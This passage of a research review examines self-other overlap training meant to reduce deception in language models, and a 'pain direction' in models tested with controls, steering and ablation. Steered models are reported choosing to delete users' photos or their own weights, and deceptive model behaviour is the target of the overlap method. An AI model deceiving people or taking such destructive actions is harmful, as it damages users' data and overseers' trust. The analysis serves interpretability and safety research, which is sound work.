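loss = −log [exp(s(selfᵢ, otherᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(selfᵢ, otherⱼ)/τ)]

Here s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every event in the batch. The loss is small only if the activations for my fire are more similar to those for your fire than to those for your flood or your wedding. Making all activations alike does not reduce it. The events would still have to include good ones as intense as the bad ones, or the model could reach a fairly low loss by matching levels of arousal.

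Control training is just as important, and the original experiments compared the trained models only with untrained models and with models asked to be honest. A second group of models could learn to overlap their representations of two other people, such as Bob and Alice, with the same loss and number of steps. A third group could learn to overlap self and other in sentences about painting a fence. If these models became as honest as the original trained models, the content of the overlap would not explain the effect.

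Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, ran some of the missing controls in a different setting. They had models write examples that respect or violate a value, cleared the context, and checked whether each model judged its examples as it had intended them. They trained three models to recognize violations of values such as physical safety, with and without an overlap loss in which "self" refers to texts the model wrote and "other" to matched texts from another source. The table shows how many percentage points the overlap loss added to accuracy on violations, and how the distance between the model's states as writer and as judge changed relative to the untrained model.

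| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over ordinary fine-tuning | 5.07 | 18.31 | 3.66 |
| Gain over fine-tuning with reweighted classes | 19.44 | 0.28 | 3.38 |
| Change in distance, ordinary fine-tuning | +11% | −33% | +10% |
| Change in distance, with the overlap loss | −53% | −37% | −5% |

All three models did better with the overlap loss than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the gains did not track the reduction in self-other distance. In Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance almost as much as the overlap loss did but left accuracy 18 points lower, while reweighting the classes nearly matched the overlap loss's accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller distance alone does not explain the improvement. Their task differs too much from deceiving a burglar to refute the original result, but their findings show that comparison with an untrained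 model can be misleading.

### Objections to overlap as a safety method

Critics of the method have mostly asked what would happen if it removed too much of the distinction between self and other. An assistant asked for coffee, for example, should bring the user a coffee and not want one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues agree that many tasks need this distinction. To preserve it, they rely on adjusting a single layer with prompts about a specific situation. They expect larger experiments to include a term in the loss that preserves the model's abilities, as their game-playing experiment did.

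Another objection is that later training could undo the overlap. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 2 when someone else eats, because it partly confuses this with its own eating, but the actual reward is 0. If each such experience halves the error, the expectation falls to 1, then 0.5, and soon to almost nothing. Defenders reply that people stay empathic despite the same pressure, so the brain presumably has some way to resist it. That seems right, but an artificial agent would then need an equivalent mechanism, and nobody has yet identified one to copy.

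It is also unclear whether the training changes the model's representation of itself. In a discussion of AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap*, the researchers call it an open problem whether words like "you" activate the right self-model. "You" in a story about burglars might activate only a representation of a character. One could test this by training on the burglar prompts and then measuring the overlap between questions about the model's own situation, such as whether its developers plan to shut it down, and the same questions about another AI system. If overlap increased only on the burglar prompts, the training would have changed how the model handles a character, and there would be little reason to expect the model to be more honest about itself.

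## A pain direction in language models, tested on self and other

Most studies of shared coding in artificial networks use only one or two of the tests described so far. Tagliabue and colleagues used controls, baselines and interventions together to test a pain direction in language models, and revised their paper twice within seven weeks as other researchers tested it. Their aim was nearly the opposite of Wyrick's, which was to find units that respond alike to self and other. They argue that a state resembling pain should respond mainly to harm to the model itself, because nobody can have someone else's pain.

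The work became notorious in late September 2026, when a GitHub user drew on it to build an "AI torture chamber" that steers small models toward pain-related language. Some coverage treated the experiments as evidence that models feel pain. Salvaggio points out in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (2026) that the original paper makes no such claim. It is also unclear whether the direction belongs to the model's "self".

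### How the direction is built

The researchers wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The other five share something with pain but contain none: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers read the residual stream at the colon. They start with v, the difference between the mean activations on pain sentences and on control sentences. They then find the directions u₁ to uₖ along which the control sentences vary most, taking enough of them to explain half of the variance, and remove these from v:

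pain direction = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (uₖ·v)uₖ, rescaled to length 1

They did this for 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and 14 were also trained to follow instructions. They built two directions per model, one from sentences in a rigid template and one from more natural sentences. On held-out natural sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Base models did about as well as the others, so the direction probably comes from learning to predict text.

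Four further sets of sentences tested what the direction responds to: intense pleasant experiences, injuries that caused no pain, sadness, and ordinary daily life. The pleasant experiences controlled for arousal, a control that human imaging studies have often lacked, and the direction separated pain from them in every model. Measured in standard deviations, the pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 and the painless-injury sentences between −0.4 and 0.3. The painless-injury sentences still scored above every control without an injury, so the direction also responds slightly to injury.

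The researchers had first looked for pain among the labeled features of sparse autoencoders in three models. They kept 110 features that distinguished pain from controls in at least three of 15 comparisons, but none tracked pain reliably. Most captured emotional expression, negative feeling in general, or situations involving injury and escape. Of seven features labeled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one became active, in at most two comparisons. Yet the same models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with "Pain". The search gives reason to distrust feature labels, but the models could still represent pain across many features with other names.

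### How much pain overlaps with fear and negative emotion

The pain direction looks almost independent of other bad states when constructed one way and very similar to them when constructed another way. The table gives average cosines.

| Pair of directions | Original recipe | All built against neutral sentences | All built against the pooled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
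| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The two pain directions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

At a cosine of 0.77, 59% of the pain direction's squared length lies along the negative-emotion direction, compared with about 4% at 0.21. To see how the recipe produces such a difference, suppose a layer represents only how bad something is and how much it hurts, with pain at (1, 1), calm and bodily sensation at (0, 0), and the other three controls at (1, 0).

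| Construction | Pain direction | Fear direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against neutral sentences | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Pain against the average control | (0.4, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.37 |
| The same, minus the controls' main variation | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

All three rows use the same layer. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their recipe makes the overlap small by construction. When built against neutral sentences, the pain direction is closer to negative emotion than the fear direction is (0.77 compared with 0.66). The original recipe can still test whether anything specific to pain remains after subtracting the shared unpleasantness, and something does. The resulting direction also overlaps with sadness, at a cosine of 0.38.

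How the pain direction is built also affects any test of self and other. If the model represents other people's suffering mainly as unpleasant, subtracting unpleasantness removes most of what the direction could have shared between self and other. In the example, someone else's suffering at (1, 0) scores 0.71 on the direction built against neutral sentences and 0 on the final direction. Repeating the self-other test with the direction built against neutral sentences would be a useful check.

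### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

The self-other test used 420 short conversations in 21 categories. In 220, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In another 100, the user is suffering, and the remaining 100 are neutral. The researchers read the activations just before the model replies and expressed each score in standard deviations from the average of all 420 conversations. The table gives averages over the 25 models and includes 60 kind messages that the researchers added later as a control.

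| | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Kindness toward the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |
| Neutral conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |

Harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering in all 25 models, and higher than neutral conversation in 23. Gaslighting scored highest (+0.85). Threats of shutdown scored +0.23 on pain but +0.70 on fear, which makes sense if the model treats them as a danger rather than a present injury.

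Zero on this scale is the average conversation, and more than half of the conversations involve harm to the model, so a negative score doesn't indicate the opposite of pain. It is still surprising that conversations about the user's suffering score lower than casual chat and factual questions. This may be because the direction's negative end promotes words such as "concern" as well as "calm", so a model could score low when it is about to comfort someone by expressing concern.

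The table contains better candidates for shared coding than the pain direction. The CMNI's formula takes the smaller of two increases over neutral, one for the model's trouble and one for the user's. This gives 0.90 for fear, 1.02 for negative emotion, 0.33 for sadness and −0.25 for pain. The fear and negative-emotion directions rise about as much for the user's trouble as for the model's, and they barely respond to kindness. They might still respond to an intense good event, since praise and sympathy are fairly mild.

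The conversations differ in the kind of trouble as well as in who is in it. The model suffers insults, pressure and rejection, while the user suffers grief, abuse, crises and broken bones. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that part of the gap may come from this difference, and they ran three checks.

### Checks on wording, grammar and target

The researchers first applied their recipe to four sets of word embeddings, averaging the fixed vectors of the words in each sentence. These averages separated pain from control sentences in the natural set with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so vocabulary accounts for much of the separation. But they did not reproduce the self-other gap. Harm to the model scored 1.03 higher than the user's suffering in the language models, while the difference was 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44 in the four sets of embeddings.

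The user's physical pain scored lowest of all 21 categories in the language models (−1.43), and it also ranked low in the embeddings, between 16th and last. Ordinary vocabulary could therefore explain much of the low score, which makes it weak evidence that models disregard other people's pain.

The harm conversations address the model as "you", while users describe their suffering with "I", so the researchers added the kind messages, which also address the model, to check whether grammatical person affected the scores. The kind messages averaged −0.03, well below harm but above neutral conversation at −0.35. Harm scored 0.78 above neutral and kindness scored 0.32 above it, so a message aimed at the model without any harm can produce about 40% of the rise. However, philosophical discussions and creative requests scored about as high as the kind messages, so the word "you" may not be the cause.

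In the most closely matched check, the researchers rewrote 60 conversations so that users aimed the same insults at themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot".

| Pain score | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| Denial of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 |
| Rude criticism | +0.25 | −0.15 |

Relative to neutral conversation, which scored −0.36, the redirected insults kept about half of the original rise. Fear and negative emotion fell much less, by 0.10 to 0.22. The pain direction therefore responds partly to hostile content, whoever it is about, and partly to whether the model is the target. The size of the second effect is uncertain because users who insult themselves also sound as if they are suffering, which itself lowers the pain score.

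### Whose pain the direction follows

At the end of a user's message, the model is both the target of the harm and the next to speak, so the conversation test can't show which of these matters. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same ambiguity in directions for the present speaker's emotions, which applied to whichever character was talking. Tagliabue and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by rewriting the harm conversations to apply to anyone and then changing who was involved.

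| Condition | Harm to whoever replies next | Other speaker's suffering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten conversations | +0.45 | −0.62 | 1.07 |
| Assistant says the user's lines, user is about to reply | +0.46 | −0.52 | 0.98 |
| Replier introduced as a nurse | +0.57 | −0.59 | 1.16 |
| Replier introduced as a talking teapot | +0.59 | −0.68 | 1.27 |
| Lines spoken between characters in a book | +0.24 | −0.30 | 0.55 |

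The most informative test swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user. The direction responded almost as strongly as before, so it does not represent only harm to the AI assistant. This suggests that it tracks harm to whoever is about to speak. When the conversation was presented as dialogue in a book, so that the model was neither the target nor one of the speakers, the gap shrank in every model. The table understates this drop because its scores are rescaled to the spread of each set. On the unscaled activations, only 22% of the gap remained in the median model.

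The researchers do not consider any of this conclusive. A single line of introduction may not make a model represent itself as a nurse or a teapot, and base models often just repeated the line in a loop. Harms that only an AI could suffer scored slightly lower (by about 0.09) when the replier was a human or an object, which hints at some connection to being an AI. A more basic problem with the role swap is that a language model can write the user's lines as well as the assistant's, so the user might count as another self the model can play.

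### What steering changes

Adding the pain direction had a similar effect on the writing of all 25 models. When continuing a neutral sentence ending in "I feel:", the models described vague discomfort at a small dose, wrote statements such as "I am a failure" at a larger one, and mostly produced repetition or nonsense at the largest. They used almost no bodily language.

The researchers also fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop automatically denying that they have feelings, then made them choose between two buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model made a destructive choice under directions of equal length.

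| Destructive choice and alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

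Random and fear directions had much smaller effects. The sadness direction came close to the pain direction when the alternative was to do nothing, but not when it was to turn on a lamp. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) got nearly the same result for the photos and the lamp in the same fine-tuned model (83% for pain and 16% for sadness). The released model without the fine-tuning gave 80% for pain and 29% for sadness.

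The choices do not seem to express a wish to cause harm. When asked separately which button was "better" and which was "worse", the steered model gave the harmful one as both answers on 52% of prompts. With buttons that also promised relief, Ferrara found that Qwen2.5-32B deleted the user's files 67% of the time when that button came first and 9% when it came second. Steering also supplies a far larger signal than ordinary conversation. Without steering, the model never pressed the harmful button in 560 choices in saved conversations where the user mistreated it.

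The steered models responded to whether steering was on, rather than seeking relief as an animal in pain might. They pressed the same button again less often if the first press had switched off the pain direction, but the difference was almost as large when the injected direction was random (58 percentage points for the pain direction and 52 for a random one). Tagliabue and colleagues list three independent reanalyses of the paper's first version and say outside replications reached similar conclusions. One of these, by Allchin and colleagues, is titled *Steering, not relief-seeking*.

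On self and other, the button results mainly show that the direction does not make the model protect itself, since the steered model deletes its own weights about as readily as the user's photos. A general disruption of harm avoidance would have the same effect, whether the direction represents the model's pain, someone else's or just the idea of pain.

Ferrara ran a more direct comparison by asking steered models how they felt and asking them to judge the tone of a neutral passage supposedly by someone else. If the direction represented the model's own pain, steering should affect self-reports more than judgments about the passage. At roughly the original dose, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of self-reports. At a higher dose, Llama-3.1-8B named it in 37.8% of self-reports and 38.3% of judgments about the passage. This favors an agent-neutral reading, but only slightly, because the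 text was so garbled that another model had to classify most of the answers, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −11 to +10 percentage points.

The signal was still present at the lower dose, even though the models did not report it. A probe reading the activations just before the answer separated injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and a small trained add-on learned to name the injected state correctly on new tasks. But the add-on did not learn a general ability to report states. When Ferrara trained one on six directions that included pain but not sadness, it called sadness "pain" in every trial with Qwen2.5-7B and in 80% of trials with Llama. It applied the nearest label it had learned, although a classifier trained on both states can clearly distinguish them.

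### Why the ablation result is weak evidence

Removing the pain direction caused no noticeable change in 24 of the 25 models. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke. It did this in none of 100 conversations before the ablation and in 26 after both pain directions were removed. Removing a fear, negative-emotion or random direction never had this effect.

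A null result is informative only if the intact models showed behavior that could be lost. They mostly agreed with a hostile user or replied that an AI has no feelings, and neither reply requires a representation of pain. The 100 test conversations also came only from the five categories of harm that had scored highest on pain. None included a suffering user, so the experiment could not have detected an effect on responses to others.

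Technical failure is a less likely explanation. Some of the methods only partly removed the direction, but the researchers also edited the weights so that the model could no longer write along it, which brought the measured activity along the direction to zero in every layer. Redundancy is harder to rule out, because the model could still represent the situation along directions for fear or negative emotion, or along directions nobody has identified, and later layers can compensate for what was removed.

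A better ablation would start from behavior that depends on who is in trouble. For example, a model might defend its work when a user insults it and comfort a user who has been insulted. Removing a shared representation should weaken both responses, while removing a representation of harm to the replier should mainly weaken the first. The control event could be a user's lottery win, which calls for congratulations.

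### The objection that the direction only tracks a topic

A critic using the name maxvision released Qwen3.5-4B-Analgesia, a small language model with the pain direction removed from its weights. According to Ferrara, maxvision argues that the direction is a topic signal, which indicates that a text is about pain regardless of who is in pain. The evidence is that directions derived from first-person and third-person sentences are nearly the same, and that insults aimed at the model do not activate the pain direction.

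Ferrara checked both claims in three other models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B), using the original sentences, which each have a first-person and a third-person version.

| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between first- and third-person pain directions | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AUROC for third-person pain on the first-person direction | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
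| First-person response divided by third-person response | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The high AUROCs show that cross-decoding works. This result is more impressive than success against calm sentences would be, because a probe that had learned only arousal or unpleasantness should have separated pain from fear and anger poorly. But the two versions of each sentence share nearly all their words, and word embeddings already separate pain from the controls fairly well, so some of the transfer probably comes from shared wording.

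The cosine of 0.63 to 0.73 between the first-person and third-person directions needs a baseline before it can count as evidence of a difference between self and other. The two original pain directions both came from first-person sentences, and their average cosine was 0.61. Changing the sentences can therefore move the direction about as much as changing "I" to "she" does. A fairer baseline would come from building two directions from separate halves of the first-person sentences, then comparing them with each other and with a third-person direction built from the same number of sentences. If the two first-person directions also had a cosine of about 0.7, there would be no evidence that switching from first to third person matters.

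The twofold difference in response is better evidence against the topic account, though it too overstates the effect. First-person sentences have an advantage because the direction was derived from them. If the two kinds of pain moved the activations equally far, but in directions with a cosine of 0.67, the third-person sentences would still score only 67% as high. Correcting for this gives approximately

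corrected ratio = response ratio × cosine

or 1.5 for Llama, 1.3 for Qwen 7B and 1.2 for Qwen 32B. The correction is rough because the recipe removes slightly different components from the two directions. It still suggests that first-person pain produces a somewhat stronger response, not one twice as strong.

The pronoun alone does not seem to explain this remainder. The projection separated first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, but the AUROC for control sentences was only 0.58 to 0.63. The release's claim may still hold for its own model, Qwen3.5-4B, which neither Ferrara nor Tagliabue and colleagues tested.

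### The same insult aimed at different people

Ferrara tested whether the target matters by presenting each of 20 insults and threats in three ways: as an attack on the assistant, as words a coworker was about to hear, and as words the user had heard from a partner. This design controls the content better than comparing insults to the model with a user's grief. The table shows how far the insults and threats in each framing raised the pain score above the scores for neutral requests in the same framing, in standard deviations of the neutral scores. The late-layer values for the coworker and the user are derived from the differences Ferrara reports.

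| Model and layer | Assistant | Coworker | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, layer 12 | 6.2 | 6.0 | lower than assistant |
| Llama 8B, layer 28 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 7B, layer 8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 7B, layer 24 | 9.7 | 24.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 32B, layer 32 | 3.6 | 3.6 | lower than assistant |
| Qwen 32B, layer 61 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Contrary to the topic release, insults to the assistant do register on the pain direction, but insults to other people register too, and more strongly in the late layers. According to Ferrara, the original researchers made their own self-other comparison at the earlier layer listed for each model. At that layer, insults to the assistant clearly register most strongly in Qwen 7B and tie with insults to the coworker in the other two models.

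Harm to the assistant scored significantly higher than both alternatives in 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in Qwen 7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen 32B. These were early and middle layers, and the order reversed at the last layer of every model. With this many layers to choose from, researchers should fix the layer in advance or choose it using different sentences from the ones they test.

The units of measurement may exaggerate some of these differences, since the rise for insults to a coworker will look large if neutral requests to a coworker vary little. A reversal that appears in all three models is therefore more convincing than any single figure, such as the 24.8 for Qwen 7B. Twenty sentences and one framing per target are also a small basis for general claims.

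The conflict with the original self-other result arises partly because "other" means different things in the two cases. In the conversations that scored lowest, users described their own grief or illness, and nobody was attacking anyone. In Ferrara, the coworker and user were targets of the same hostility as the assistant. A direction that responds mainly to hostility, rejection and worthlessness, and slightly more strongly when the target is about to reply, would fit both sets of results. It would also fit the result for the redirected insults, which kept their hostile words but no longer had an attacker, and had about half their original effect.

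### Shared content and extra weight on the self

There is good evidence that, for sentences about people, models' representations of first-person and third-person pain share much of their pain-specific content. Fear, anger and intense pleasure do not produce the same response, so salience is a poor explanation for the overlap. The overlap is closer to an agent-neutral concept of pain than to simulation, since nothing in the steering experiments suggests that representing another's pain triggers the model's responses to its own pain. The shared part would probably look even larger if the direction were built against neutral sentences, but it would then be less specific to pain.

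The direction also seems to give extra weight to first-person pain. Ferrara found this in nearly every layer of three models, although the effect is modest after correcting for how the direction was built. The claim that the direction responds specifically to harm aimed at the model is much less secure, because the response to such harm persists when the user is about to reply, and in late layers it is weaker than the response to harm aimed at other people.

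The most useful next experiment would vary the kind of trouble and its target separately. Researchers could write messages in which the replier, the other speaker or an absent third person is insulted, loses something important or wins a prize, and record the scores for pain, fear and negative emotion at layers fixed in advance. If the pain score depends mostly on whether the trouble is an insult, the original gap came largely from the content of the messages. If it depends on the target for both insults and losses but not for prizes, the direction responds more strongly to the replier's own trouble. Researchers could look for shared coding mainly in the fear and negative emotion scores, since these already rise for both the model and the user.
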